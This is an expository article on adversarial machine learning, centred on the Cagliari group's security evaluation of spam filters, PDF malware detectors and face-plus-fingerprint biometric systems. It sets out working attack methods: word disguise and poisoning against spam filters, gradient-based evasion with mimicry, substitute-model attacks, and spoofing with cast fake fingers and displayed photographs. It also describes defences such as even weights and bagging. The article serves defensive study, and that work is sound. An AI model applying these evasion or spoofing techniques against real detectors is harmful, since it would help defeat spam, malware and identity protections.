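# Designing classifiers that stay robust when attackers adapt

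## Why a classifier that tests well can fail against an opponent

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, network operators use them to detect intrusions, and fingerprint readers use them to tell enrolled users from impostors. Most are built with machine learning, in which an algorithm derives the sorting rule from examples that people have labelled. In all of these uses, some inputs come from people who lose out when the rule works and who can change what they submit. Adversarial machine learning studies this situation. Much of the field began with work on spam, and one of its longest-running groups, led by Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera and Fabio Roli at the University of Cagliari in Italy, has worked since 2008 on designing classifiers that remain effective after attackers adapt.

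The literature describes a contest between a designer, who builds and runs the classifier, and an attacker, who changes data to make it fail. The standard methods for building and testing classifiers don't account for the attacker, so a classifier can score almost perfectly on its tests and still fail when attacked. A very small spam filter illustrates how this happens.

### A spam filter on six words

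A classifier does not work on an email directly. It works on features, which are numbers computed from the email. In the simplest text filters each feature records whether a particular word occurs: 1 if it does, 0 if it does not. A linear classifier gives every feature a weight, adds up the weights of the words present, and adds a constant, the bias. For features x₁ to x₆ with weights w₁ to w₆ and bias b, the linear score is

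g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ + b

and the filter flags the email as spam when the score is above zero. Some authors leave out the bias and compare the weighted sum with a threshold T, which is the same rule with b = −T. Real filters have used this design. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, is a linear classifier over several hundred yes-or-no tests, as Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, point out.

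Suppose that the filter has a bias of −2.5 and these weights:

| Word | prize | free | click | report | agenda | seminar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +5 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

An email containing "prize", "free" and "click" scores 5 + 1 + 1 − 2.5 = 4.5, and the filter flags it. If the spammer writes "pr1ze" instead, a human reader still understands the word, but the filter has no feature for it and counts only the other two. The score is 1 + 1 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the email passes. The spammer could also keep the sales pitch and add words typical of ordinary mail. That takes more work because "seminar" and "agenda" together lower the score only to 0.5, so the email needs all three words with negative weights to get through.

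A filter can raise a false alarm by labelling a legitimate input malicious, or miss a detection by labelling a malicious input legitimate. The designer can trade one error for the other by moving the bias. With a bias of −1.5, the email disguised with "pr1ze" scores 0.5 and the filter catches it, but the filter now also flags every legitimate email that contains "free" and "click" and none of the other four words. Those emails have the same features as the disguised spam, so no bias can separate them.

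### What an ordinary test measures

The usual test splits a collection of labelled examples. The learning algorithm sets the weights using one part, the training data, and the designer counts errors on another, the test data, which the algorithm has not used. Cross-validation gets more out of the same collection by repeating the test. The designer cuts the collection into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, repeats this until each part has been the test data once, and averages the results.

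All of this depends on the stationarity assumption, which *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) defines as the assumption that future data will have the same distribution as the training set. This means that each combination of features x and label y is as probable during use as during training, or p_test(x, y) = p_train(x, y). *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) explains that this assumption allows a designer to minimise errors on the training set as a stand-in for errors on unseen data.

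Cross-validation cannot check the assumption that a classifier will face data like its training data, because it relies on that assumption. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, note that it draws training and test sets from the same collection, so that ideally both follow that collection's distribution. The resulting figure estimates performance on more data from that distribution.

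In their 2010 article, Biggio and colleagues give two reasons why results on such a collection are a poor guide to performance under attack. First, its malicious examples may never have been altered to evade detection. The training set of a standard fingerprint system, for instance, contains no fake fingerprints. Second, where the collection does include attacks, as spam collections usually do, the attackers were trying to beat the filters in use at the time, not the one now being designed.

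The same article shows how large the gap can be. The Cagliari group trained a logistic regression filter, a common kind of linear classifier, on the first 20,000 emails of a public collection from 2007 and tested it on the next 20,000. The filter scored 0.0994 on a measure that counted detections only at false-alarm rates of up to 10%, where a perfect score was 0.1. The group then simulated an attacker who knew every weight and changed the most influential words in each spam email first. Changing fewer than 20 words per email lowered the score to 0.08, and with enough changes it fell to zero, meaning every spam email passed. The original score gave the designer no warning of this weakness. The test was deliberately harsh, since the simulated attacker edited the list of features directly and never had to write an email that still made sense. The results are therefore closer to a worst case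 than to a forecast.

### Why an attacker is different from noise and from drift

An attacker differs from random error by choosing which feature to change. If an accident switches one of the flagged email's six features at random, the email gets through only if that feature is "prize", because any other single change leaves the score at 1.5 or higher. The accident therefore succeeds one time in six, and would hardly ever succeed in a filter with 20,000 words, while the attacker changes the feature that matters every time.

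Biggio points out in the lecture slides *Wild Patterns* that communication engineers made the same distinction long ago. In Claude Shannon's model of a noisy channel, errors fall at random, and a very damaging number of them is improbable. In Richard Hamming's model, errors may fall in the worst possible places, and only their number is limited. Robustness against an attacker is a problem of Hamming's type. The limit on the number of errors corresponds to what this field calls attack strength, the largest change the designer assumes the attacker can make, such as the maximum number of words altered in an email.

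Drift is hard to tell apart from attack because both change the data over time. Legitimate mail changes as people take up new subjects and slang, and some learning methods track such changes. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) explains that these methods do not solve the problem because they let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier. An attacker, by definition, responds to the classifier. Lowering the weight on "prize" affects which word the spammer will disguise next, but has no effect on next month's slang.

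Image spam followed this pattern closely, as *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) recounts. Around 2005, spammers began putting their text into attached pictures, which text filters did not examine. Designers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that reads text in pictures. Spammers then covered the pictures with random marks, much like the distorted letters websites use to block bots, and the reading software failed. Designers moved on to classifiers trained on the images' visual properties. Spammers created each new kind of spam in response to the previous filter, so no sample of older mail, however large, would have contained it.

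Drift and attacks also call for different tests. According to Biggio and colleagues, a designer dealing with drift wants to know whether the classifier recovers quickly after the data changes. The aim in testing against an attacker is to find the attacks that matter before putting the classifier into use.

Retraining, the usual remedy for drift, also helps the attacker. A filter that retrains on recent mail keeps up with new vocabulary, but spammers send some of that mail. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that a continuously trained system gives attackers a chance to shape how it changes, and that a gradual attack may be hard to detect.

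### Kinds of attack

Most later work classifies attacks using the scheme that Barreno and colleagues introduced in that 2006 paper and developed in 2010. The scheme sorts attacks by whether they alter the training data, what harm they do, and how selective the attacker is about which inputs are misclassified.

**Evasion and poisoning.** Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that a trained classifier mislabels it. Spelling "prize" as "Pr1ze" is evasion, since it leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. Poisoning means inserting or changing training data so that the classifier learned from it is wrong. (The Berkeley papers call these exploratory and causative attacks.) In a toy example of poisoning from Barreno and colleagues, a spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends out the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really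 want it?" A filter that only checks which words occur cannot tell the two apart. If it retrains on the harmless version as legitimate mail, it becomes more likely to let the pitch through. The filter has to retrain before the campaign starts, though, and words that strongly indicate spam are harder to make look legitimate.

An integrity violation is a missed detection that lets a malicious input through. An availability violation makes the system unusable for legitimate users, usually through false alarms. The 2010 paper gives the example of a merchant who might want a security system to block a competitor's customers. An attacker can cause an availability violation by poisoning the training data. Suppose an attacker sends the six-word filter a stream of blatant spam that repeatedly uses the word "seminar". Retraining raises the weight on "seminar" from −3, and if it passes +2.5, the filter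 will flag a legitimate email that contains that word and none of the others. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make SpamBayes, a real statistical filter, useless.

Later versions of the Berkeley scheme, including the one Biggio and colleagues used in 2014, add privacy to cover attacks that extract confidential information from a classifier. For example, an attacker might submit many samples to a biometric system and use its outputs to work out what an enrolled user's trait looks like.

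A **targeted** attack concerns one input or a few, such as a specific email that has to reach a specific person. An **indiscriminate** attack, such as most bulk spam, succeeds if the classifier errs on any of a broad class of inputs. The Berkeley group treats the distinction as a matter of degree. In some newer papers, "targeted" instead means that the attack forces one chosen wrong label, for instance by making an image classifier report a particular object. Biggio and Roli treat that as a separate property.

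The three distinctions are independent, and a defence against one combination may not work against another. Cleaning the training data, for example, does not help against a disguised word such as "pr1ze". The distinctions also determine what damage the designer should expect. An integrity attack does harm through missed detections, an availability attack does harm through false alarms, and a targeted attack concentrates the damage on so few inputs that the average error rate barely changes.

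### A short history

Researchers had already fooled fingerprint readers with artificial fingers in the early 2000s, before there was a theory of attacks on classifiers. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs. They assumed that the adversary knew the filter completely. Lowd and Meek found this unrealistic, and in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) they studied an attacker who has to learn about the filter by sending it messages and seeing which get through. The Berkeley classification of attacks followed in 2006. The Cagliari group's work on the subject goes back to 2008, when Biggio, Fumera and Roli proposed hiding the decision rule from the attacker by making it partly random, in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*. Their 2010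 article studied combinations of linear classifiers, and their 2014 article set out a general procedure for testing a classifier against simulated attacks. Meanwhile, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* extended the study of poisoning from simple anomaly detectors to support vector machines, one of the standard learning algorithms of the time.

Much of the early work on evasion concerned linear classifiers, where anyone who knows the weights can see which word to change. Some hoped that non-linear classifiers, which combine features in more complicated ways, would be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of files against a non-linear detector of malicious PDFs, but succeeded half the time against a linear one. Biggio's slides contrast that result with a paper he published the same year with Laskov,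 Roli and others, which used the slope of the classifier's score to find damaging changes and evaded non-linear classifiers too. At the end of 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues circulated a paper, presented in 2014, showing that deep neural networks for recognising objects mislabel images after changes too small for a person to notice. It drew a great deal of attention, and many later authors took it for the beginning of the field. Biggio and Roli dispute this in their survey. They have an obvious stake in the matter, but the dates support them, since the study of classifiers under attack was already ten years old by 2014.

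## Describing the attacker and testing before deployment

By the early 2010s many researchers had simulated attacks on classifiers, but most of their procedures were built for one application and one attack and could not be reused for other problems. In 2014, Biggio and colleagues published a general procedure. The designer first writes an attacker model, which states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to do. The designer then works out the most damaging attack such an attacker could carry out, adds it to the test data and measures the classifier's performance again. A security evaluation repeats this measurement with increasingly strong attacks before the classifier is deployed.

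### The attacker model

The model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal is a quantity the attacker tries to maximise or minimise. Biggio and colleagues base it on two distinctions from the Berkeley scheme, the kind of harm and how selective the attacker is. For example, a bulk spammer wants to maximise the share of spam that gets through, while someone trying to reconstruct one enrolled user's fingerprint wants to do so with as few trial submissions as possible.

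An attacker may know some components of a classifier without knowing others, so the model lists five kinds of knowledge separately:

- the training data
- the set of features
- the learning algorithm and the kind of rule it produces, for example that the rule is linear
- the parameters of the trained rule, such as its weights
- any feedback, such as the label the classifier gives to a message sent as a trial

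Biggio and colleagues advise designers to assume that very little of this will stay secret.

To describe the attacker's capability, the designer decides four things: whether the attacker can alter training data or only inputs at the time of use, whether the attacker can change the proportions of the two classes, how many examples of each class the attacker controls, and which features the attacker can change and how far. The last decision draws on most of what the designer knows about the application. For example, some features can only change together, and a malicious program must still run after the changes to be useful to the attacker. This decision also sets the attack strength, as a limit such as 20 altered words per email.

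The model assumes that the attacker is rational. Once the designer has specified the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, the attack is therefore the solution to an optimisation problem. The attacker picks the change that best serves the goal, given what they know and which changes they can make. A careless attacker would do less damage, so the assumption is cautious, provided that the rest of the description is right.

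### Building test data that contain attacks

To turn an attacker model into test data, the framework describes how the data arise. Let Y be the label, legitimate (L) or malicious (M), and let X be the features. The framework adds a variable A, which is true (T) if the attacker has manipulated the example and false (F) if not. The model is

p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A|Y) p(X|Y, A)

Here p(Y) gives the proportions of the two classes, p(A|Y) gives the fraction of each class that the attacker manipulates, and p(X|Y, A) describes the manipulated and untouched examples in each class. The framework drops the stationarity assumption only for manipulated examples, so p(X|Y, A = F) is still the distribution in the designer's own collection. It models training and test data separately, so that evasion changes the test model and poisoning changes the training model.

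The designer then builds a test set one example at a time:

1. Draw a label y from p(Y).
2. Draw a, manipulated or untouched, from p(A|Y = y).
3. Draw the features from p(X|Y = y, A = a). If no formula for this distribution exists, pick an example at random from a collection of that type and leave it there for later draws.

The collection of untouched examples is ordinary held-out data. The designer makes the collection of manipulated examples by applying the simulated attack to held-out malicious examples. This step can use any method of simulating an attack, so the same procedure works for both spam filters and fingerprint readers, but the result can be no more realistic than the simulation.

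Suppose that half of a test set is spam and that spammers disguise 60% of that spam. The test set is then 50% legitimate email, 20% untouched spam and 30% disguised spam. If the filter catches 95% of untouched spam and 40% of disguised spam, it catches 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 40% = 62% of all spam. An ordinary test, with no disguised spam, would have given 95%. The result depends heavily on the 60% figure, which the designer has to guess. Biggio and colleagues avoided this guess in their spam and biometric studies by assuming that the attacker manipulates every malicious example.

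### Choosing between eight spam filters

In their 2014 article, Biggio and colleagues applied the procedure to the choice of a learning algorithm and vocabulary size for a linear filter over words. They compared eight filters, using either a support vector machine or logistic regression with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words. The data came from TREC 2007, a public collection of about 75,000 emails. They trained every filter on the first 10,000 emails in order of arrival and tested it on the next 10,000.

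Their simulated spammer knows every weight and the threshold, cannot touch the training data or anyone's legitimate mail, and may insert or disguise any words in a spam email up to a maximum number, n_max. The best attack on an email x is the version x′ that solves

minimise Σ wᵢx′ᵢ, subject to Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ n_max

where the second sum counts the altered words. In a linear filter each change lowers the score by a fixed amount, whatever else the spammer does, so finding the solution takes no search. The spammer goes through the words from the largest weight to the smallest, ignoring signs, disguises those that count towards spam, inserts those that count against it, and stops after n_max changes. Against the six-word filter from the previous section, an email scoring 4.5 drops to −0.5 after one change, which disguises "prize", and to −3.5 after a second, which inserts "seminar".

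The measure came from the group's 2010 article, and a perfect filter scores 0.1 on it. Plotting the score against n_max produces a security evaluation curve. The left end, at n_max = 0, is the ordinary test result, and the slope shows how quickly the filter fails as the attack gets stronger.

With no words altered, the eight filters performed almost alike, so an ordinary test would have given the designer no reason to prefer any of them. Under attack, logistic regression with 20,000 words performed clearly better than the rest at every attack strength, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. But the performance of all eight filters still fell to zero somewhere between 30 and 50 altered words, at which point every spam email got through.

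The evaluation therefore gave the designer a reason to choose one filter, but it didn't make any of them safe against a spammer with this much knowledge and freedom. The size of that filter's advantage is also uncertain because it was measured on only one split of one collection. The simulation, like the one from 2010, altered lists of features instead of real emails.

### Perfect fakes and real ones

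The biometric study in the same article tested a common belief among designers that a system checking both face and fingerprint is harder to fool than one checking either alone, because an impostor would have to fake both.

In such a system, one program compares the submitted fingerprint with a stored template and another does the same for the face. Each returns a matching score, which is higher the closer the resemblance. The system then combines the two scores, x = (x_fing, x_face). Biggio and colleagues used a common method, the likelihood ratio, which accepts the user if

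p(x | genuine) / p(x | impostor) ≥ t

for some threshold t. Their simulated impostor knows whom to impersonate and which traits the system checks, but not how it combines the scores, and can fake only one trait.

Making hundreds of fake fingers is slow, so the group assumed perfect fakes, which score exactly as the real trait would. They could then simulate the attack by simply replacing the impostor's score on the faked trait with a genuine user's score. The scores came from a public set covering 517 users, with one genuine attempt per user and 266,772 impostor attempts.

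A designer who tests without fakes might choose the threshold at which the system accepts 90% of genuine attempts and 0.1% of impostor attempts. At that threshold, an impostor with only a perfect fake face got in 10% of the time, and one with only a perfect fake fingerprint got in about 70% of the time.

This can happen because the group treated the two scores as independent within each class, which makes the likelihood ratio the product of a fingerprint ratio and a face ratio. Suppose the threshold is 100 and a perfect fake fingerprint has a ratio of 10,000. If the impostor's own face has a ratio of 0.05, the product is 500 and the system lets the impostor in. A strong fingerprint match has such a high ratio because impostors almost never produced one in the data used to build the rule.

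One objection to assuming perfect fakes is that nobody makes them, and Biggio and colleagues acknowledged in the article that the assumption may be too pessimistic. They were already testing the assumption with real fakes. In *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) confirmed that an impostor can defeat a two-trait system by faking one trait, but also found that assuming perfect fakes can overstate the danger.

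The fakes varied widely in quality. *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks* (Akhtar, 2012), a doctoral thesis from the same group, describes how they were made. Volunteers pressed their fingers into a soft mould, and the researchers cast copies in silicone, latex, gelatin and alginate. For faces, they showed the camera a photograph of the target on a laptop screen. Some photographs came from the same sessions as the system's test images, while others were personal pictures the volunteers provided, like those an attacker might find on a social network.

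In a later paper the group put numbers on the differences. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, found that scores from fakes generally fall between those of impostors and those of genuine users. They modelled a fake's score as a blend,

S_fake = α S_genuine + (1 − α) S_impostor

where α varies at random from one fake to the next. A perfect fake has α = 1, and a fake no better than the impostor's own trait has α = 0. As a measure of how dangerous a kind of fake is, they took the probability that α exceeds 0.5. It was about 99% for on-screen photographs taken in the same sessions as the test images and 90% for printed photographs, but practically zero for personal pictures and for wearable masks. Among fingerprints it was 36% for the best group of casts, which included the latex ones, and 12% for gelatin.

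The perfect-fake assumption is nearly accurate for a good photograph but much less accurate for a cast finger, so the 70% for fingerprints is the less realistic of the two figures from 2014. Even so, the 2016 tests, which used a different system and newer fakes, contradicted the belief that two traits protect each other. When set to reject 2% of genuine users, the ordinary likelihood ratio accepted almost no impostors without fakes but 38% of those who presented a physical fake fingerprint, although the 38% figure varied widely between runs.

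### Testing non-linear classifiers

The spam attack works because a linear filter gives each word a fixed weight. In a non-linear classifier, the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) explains that earlier methods for simulating evasion covered only linear classifiers and those that divide the inputs into two regions, one of which is convex. A region is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Neural networks and most support vector machines are neither type of classifier.

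*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) replaced the weights with the gradient of the score. The gradient, ∇g(x), lists how fast the score g changes as each feature increases from its value in the current input x. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same everywhere. For other classifiers it varies with x, so the simulated attacker recomputes it after each small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If a step takes the input further from the original than the permitted distance d_max, the procedure moves it back to that limit. The attacker continues past the decision boundary because a designer could stop an input that had only just crossed it by shifting the threshold slightly.

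For a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, a common non-linear type, the score is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples xᵢ:

g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

The label yᵢ is +1 for malicious examples and −1 for legitimate ones, αᵢ is the importance that training gave to the example, and γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The direction of steepest descent is

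−∇g(x) = 2γ Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ)

Each step therefore moves away from nearby malicious examples and towards nearby legitimate ones. Far from all training examples, the exponentials are close to zero, so the gradient gives almost no guidance.

Flat regions of this kind can stop the search before it succeeds. A point in such a region may also evade the attacker's estimate of the classifier but fail against the real one, because the training data contain little information about such inputs. To deal with both problems, the group added a second term, which they called mimicry, to the quantity the search minimises. This term rewards inputs that resemble known legitimate examples.

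They tried the method on detectors of malicious PDF files. Each feature was the number of times a certain keyword occurred in the file's structure. Removing content from a PDF tends to break it, while adding content is easy, so they assumed the attacker could only increase these counts. They randomly split 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files into equal training and test sets, and did this five times. They set each detector to raise false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate files and let the attacker add up to 50 keywords.

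The linear support vector machine missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. The non-linear version could also be evaded, but it took more additions, so the hope that non-linear classifiers would be harder to evade had some basis. The neural networks at first seemed far more robust than either.

That impression came from the attack, which relied on a gradient that becomes very small when a network is confident. The output of these networks runs from 0 to 1, and their gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). At the decision boundary, where g is 0.5, this factor is 0.25, but for a file that the network rates malicious at 0.999 it is about 250 times smaller. For most malicious files, the search stopped after a few steps without evading detection. Adding mimicry gave the search a direction to follow, and the networks missed many more files. Against the linear classifier, mimicry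 made the attack weaker because it led the search away from the most direct path. A designer who ran only one version of the attack on all the detectors would have misjudged at least one of them. Later researchers found the same problem in many published defences, as a later section discusses.

The group also simulated an attacker who knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained detector nor its training data. This attacker collects 100 files, submits them to the detector, trains a substitute on the resulting labels and attacks the substitute. Without mimicry, the files made this way evaded the real detector almost as often as those made with full knowledge. Keeping the weights secret therefore protected these detectors very little, at least against someone who can submit files and see the result.

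Biggio and colleagues concluded from the flat regions that a classifier should not label an input legitimate merely because it looks unlike known malware, since it may look unlike legitimate files too. If the classifier accepts only inputs close to known legitimate ones, the attacker has to imitate them, which may be impossible for a file that must also carry a working exploit. The group expected such a classifier to raise more false alarms.

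### How far the ranking can be trusted

Biggio and colleagues claim that security evaluation leads to better design choices. Their spam study supports this for the attack they simulated, and their 2016 biometric paper tests whether such choices hold up against other attacks. They compared ten rules for combining face and fingerprint scores, first under simulated attacks and then with real fakes not used to build the simulation. They scored each rule by a weighted average of false acceptances, giving half the weight to impostors without fakes and a quarter each to fake fingerprints and fake faces. Every rule rejected 2% of genuine users. The table shows five of the ten rules.

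| Rule for combining the two scores | Average under simulated fakes | Average under real fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine trained on simulated fakes | 14.0% | 9.3% |
| Product of the two scores | 17.1% | 7.1% |
| Likelihood ratio adjusted for simulated fakes | 19.7% | 8.8% |
| Ordinary likelihood ratio | 23.4% | 10.2% |
| Likelihood ratio adjusted for perfect fakes | 25.8% | 13.7% |

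The simulation overstated the danger for every rule because the group deliberately simulated the most effective kinds of fake. It ranked the five rules roughly correctly, and the same rule did worst in simulation and in reality. That rule was designed around perfect fakes, so an attacker model that is too pessimistic can lead to a worse design as well as an overestimate of the danger. A designer following the simulation would have picked the support vector machine, but multiplying the two scores did better against the real fakes. The results varied so much between runs that the top three rules are close to a tie.

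Biggio and colleagues also ran the simulation over a wide range of values for α, to allow for fakes that nobody has made yet, and reported a band of results instead of a single figure. Results for the new fakes nearly always fell inside the band. This is an easy test to pass, because the band runs from fakes that hardly help the impostor to fakes that are almost perfect. The test also covers only attacks that work by raising a matching score.

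A simulation gives no information about attacks outside the attacker model. In the framework's equation, p(X|Y, A = T) omits any attack the designer has not thought of, so the test set contains no example of it. A designer who tested a text filter in 2004 against spammers altering up to 50 words would have had no warning of image spam. Similarly, the 2013 attacker model for PDF detectors allowed only additions, so robustness to it did not establish robustness to deletions. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, a 2018 survey, describes a later attack by Xu and colleagues that also deletes content, but notes that this attack may need too many queries to the detector to be practical when time or access is limited.

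Writing the assumptions down does make such gaps easier to find, because a reader can ask what would happen if each one were wrong. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial biometric recognition*, used the framework to sort known and new weaknesses of biometric systems. In one of their two examples, they showed how to counter an attack that exploits a previously unknown weakness in a face-recognition system that updates its stored templates during use.

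In 2014, Biggio and colleagues stated two limits of their framework. First, the evaluation is empirical, so its results depend on the data used. A mathematical analysis could avoid this dependence, they note, but it needs a complete formal description of the problem and of the attacker's behaviour, which may be very difficult to develop for a real application. Second, because the framework is meant for any application, it offers only general guidance on simulating attacks, and the designer has to supply the details that make an attack on a particular system realistic.

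## Even weights and combined classifiers

One disguised word can get an obvious spam email past the six-word filter because "prize" holds 5 of its 12 points of weight. In *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, Kolcz and Teo (2009) proposed spreading the weight more evenly, so that a spammer would have to change more words to get the same effect. According to Biggio and colleagues' (2010) account of the argument, a learning algorithm gives the largest weights to the words that best separate spam from legitimate mail in the training data, and a spammer can guess fairly well which words those are.

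### What even weights gain and cost

Suppose the designer keeps the bias of −2.5 but makes every weight 2 in size:

| Word | prize | free | click | report | agenda | seminar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | +5 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Even weight | +2 | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

An email containing "prize", "free" and "click" now scores 2 + 2 + 2 − 2.5 = 3.5. Disguising "prize" lowers the score to 1.5, and the filter still flags the email. The spammer needs a second change to lower the score to −0.5, whereas one change was enough before.

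The even filter also makes new mistakes. A legitimate email with "free" and "click" and none of the other words used to score −0.5, but now it scores 1.5 and is wrongly flagged as spam. Neither changing the weights nor moving the bias can prevent this while still catching the disguised spam, because the two emails have the same features. A spam email whose only listed word is "prize" used to score 2.5, but now it scores −0.5 and gets through, because the filter gives "prize" no more weight than "free". Biggio and colleagues therefore expected that a designer might have to give up some accuracy on unaltered mail to gain robustness.

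To compare filters with thousands of words, they condensed weight evenness into a single number, using a curve that Kolcz and Teo had proposed. Let F(k) be the share of the total absolute weight that the k largest of the n weights hold. Then

E = 2/(n − 1) × [n − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n))]

E is 0 if one feature has all the weight and 1 if all the weights are equal in size. The original filter's weights, from largest to smallest, are 5, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1. F therefore takes the values 5/12, 8/12, 9/12, 10/12, 11/12 and 1, which add up to 4.58, so E = 2/5 × (6 − 4.58) = 0.57. For the even filter, the values of F add up to 3.5, so E = 1.

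### Training against deleted words

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, published three years before Kolcz and Teo's work, Globerson and Roweis (2006) described another way to stop a classifier from relying too much on any one feature. They treated training as a game against an opponent who deletes up to K features from each example, choosing the deletions that most harm the current classifier. They intended the method to handle dead camera pixels as well as spammers.

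Their starting point was the support vector machine, which measures its error on a training example with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·g(x)). Here g(x) is the score and y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The loss is zero only if the example is on the correct side of the boundary with at least one point to spare. Globerson and Roweis replaced it with

max(0, 1 − y·g(x) + s(x))

where s(x) is the most that deleting K features can take off y·g(x). Take the email with "prize", "free" and "click", and let K be 1. The ordinary loss is zero under both sets of weights, so this email gives ordinary training no reason to prefer either. The worst-case loss is 1 − 4.5 + 5 = 1.5 under the original weights, while under the even weights 1 − 3.5 + 2 is negative and the loss is zero.

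The opponent does best by targeting the K features that contribute most to the correct answer, which can be identified without a search. Globerson and Roweis could therefore write the whole game as a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. However, the number of variables grew with the number of examples multiplied by the number of features, so in 2006 the method was practical only for roughly a thousand of each.

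Globerson and Roweis tested their method on two spam collections, training on only 50 emails at a time, and compared it with an ordinary support vector machine as they deleted more words from the test emails. On a public collection, their method made fewer errors at every level of deletion, even when no words were deleted. On 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, it did better up to about 20 deletions, after which both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class. The method also lost less accuracy on handwritten digits with missing pixels. But these tests deleted features at random, and they tuned K on data with the same number of deletions as the test data. The results are therefore good evidence that the method handles lost features, but weaker evidence that it handles spammers, who choose what to delete. Spammers can also add words, which this game does not allow.

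### Averaging many filters

Kolcz and Teo's method is simpler. The designer trains several linear filters, each on a random subset of the words, and averages their scores. When a subset lacks "prize", training gives the weaker words more weight, so the average gives less weight to "prize" and more to the rest. An average of linear filters is a linear filter with the averaged weights, so it runs as fast as a single one.

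Biggio and colleagues noticed that this was nearly the same as the random subspace method, an established way of building more accurate classifiers. They asked whether bagging, a related technique, would even out the weights too. Bagging gives each classifier all the features but a different training set, which the designer draws at random from the original examples with replacement, so that some examples appear several times and others not at all. (It also limits the influence of poisoned examples, as a later section explains.)

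They tested both techniques on the 20,000 training and 20,000 test emails from their 2010 experiment, combining 5, 10 or 20 filters and varying the size of the random subsets and samples. They then did the same with SpamAssassin, using 549 of its yes-or-no tests as features. The table gives the evenness E for a single filter and the range of E across the combinations.

| Features and learning algorithm | Single filter | Bagging | Random subsets |
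|---|---|---|---|
| Words, support vector machine | 0.233 | 0.252–0.274 | 0.192–0.251 |
| Words, logistic regression | 0.309 | 0.330–0.346 | 0.258–0.342 |
| SpamAssassin, support vector machine | 0.147 | 0.126–0.162 | 0.177–0.434 |
| SpamAssassin, logistic regression | 0.200 | 0.190–0.206 | 0.213–0.287 |

Bagging always made the word filters more robust against a spammer who knew every weight, and it slightly improved their ordinary accuracy. Random subsets helped logistic regression a little when the group combined ten or more filters. They never made the support vector machines more robust, even in the combinations where E rose slightly, so a small gain in evenness doesn't guarantee a gain in robustness. Every filter still failed completely once the spammer could change enough words.

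The result was reversed on SpamAssassin, where random subsets helped and bagging made almost no difference. Biggio and colleagues suggest this is because only nine of SpamAssassin's tests, those reporting the output of its built-in text classifier, separate spam from legitimate mail very well. Many random subsets contain few or none of the nine, whereas bagging keeps all of them in every filter.

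SpamAssassin's developers adjust its weights by hand because they do not trust a learning algorithm to produce robust ones. Their default weights had an evenness of 0.601, far higher than any the learning algorithms produced. Without an attack, the default weights scored 0.0974, compared with about 0.098 for the learned filters. When the spammer knew the weights, they were much more robust than either single learned filter, though some of the random-subset combinations did as well or better under strong attacks.

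That advantage depended on what the spammer knew. When the simulated spammer had only a rough idea of which tests mattered, the single learned filters held up about as well as the default weights, and against random changes they did better. This makes sense because a random change does as much damage as a carefully chosen one when all weights are equal, while in an uneven filter most random changes hit features with little weight. The word filters were also much harder to evade without accurate knowledge. Lowering the logistic regression filter's score to 0.08 took fewer than 20 changes with the correct ranking of the words, more than 60 with a partly scrambled ranking, and more than 400 at random.

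### Matching the penalty to the attack

Most learning algorithms already limit the weights by adding a penalty for their size to the training error. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, used earlier results from robust optimisation to work out which penalty suits which attack. The rule follows from how far an attack can lower a linear score:

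| Limit on the attacker | Largest possible fall in the score | What to penalise |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to all features add up to at most d | d × the largest absolute weight | the largest weight |
| Euclidean distance from the original is at most d | d × the square root of the sum of squared weights | the squared weights |
| Each feature changes by at most d | d × the sum of absolute weights | the sum of absolute weights |

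The limit in the top row applies to a spammer who wants to alter as few words as possible, because each altered word counts as a change of 1. The designer should then penalise the largest weight, which pushes the weights towards equal size. This justifies Kolcz and Teo's idea for attackers limited in this way. Evening out the weights would gain nothing if the features were continuous, like the brightness of pixels, and an attacker could shift each of them slightly. The absolute weights of both six-word filters add up to 12, so such an attacker could lower either score by the same amount.

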